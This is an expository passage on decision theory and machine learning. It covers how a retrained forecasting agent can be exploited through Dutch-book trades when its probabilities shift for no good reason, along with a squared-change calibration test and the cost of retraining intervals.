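An agent that keeps learning can be coherent at every moment and still make choices on Friday that conflict with the ones it made on Monday. Whether that conflict is a fault depends on why the agent changed.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a restaurant has a 60 percent chance of still being open in two years, and buys a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it is. A health inspection is due. The forecaster gives the restaurant a two-in-three chance of passing, which would raise the probability to 80 percent, and a one-in-three chance of failing, which would lower it to 20 percent. The restaurant fails, and the forecaster sells the ticket for 20 cents, losing 40 cents. This loss wasn't certain before the inspection, because a pass would have made the ticket worth 80 cents. The two possible new probabilities, weighted by their chances, average 60 percent,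 as coherence requires.

Now suppose there is no inspection. The developer retrains the forecaster, and the probability falls to 50 percent only because the new run processed its data in a different order. The next update returns it to 60 percent. A trader who foresees this pattern sells the forecaster a ticket for 60 cents, buys it back for 50, and repeats the trade after every second update. Each cycle costs the forecaster 10 cents, even though the forecasts it makes at any one time may be perfectly consistent with each other. Preferences can fail in the same way. A purchasing program that pays a fee to change suppliers after one update, and another to change back after the next, has spent money to end up where it began, like the job candidate who paid the dean.

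A developer often can't tell from a single case which kind of change has occurred, but can test a model over many questions. If a coherent agent starts with probability p, the squared changes in that probability, including the final change when the answer becomes known, have an expected sum of p(1 − p). For the restaurant this is 0.24, of which the inspection contributes 0.08 and the final outcome 0.16. If a model's forecast moved by 10 percentage points at each of 100 updates, its squared changes would add up to 1.0 before the outcome was known. A single forecast may exceed its expected sum by chance, but if a model's forecasts exceed theirs on average, the model is either badly calibrated or changing its answers without good reason.

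The Go programs that track the current game re-estimate their weights before every move, so they could abandon one sound plan for another halfway through, as the searchless chess network sometimes did. The experiments counted wins and didn't measure how often this happened. An agent can reduce such conflicts by updating only between groups of connected decisions, or by keeping a record of its commitments and breaking one only when it expects to gain more than it loses by switching.

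Conflicts with earlier choices also add to the cost of each update. If every retraining in the first example caused 3 million in broken plans and switching fees, its full cost would be 4 million. The best interval between retrainings would double to about 63,000 decisions, and the average cost per decision would double to about 126. Fresh computation would then compare more favorably, unless it caused similar conflicts, as it can when two runs of an unchanged model disagree.
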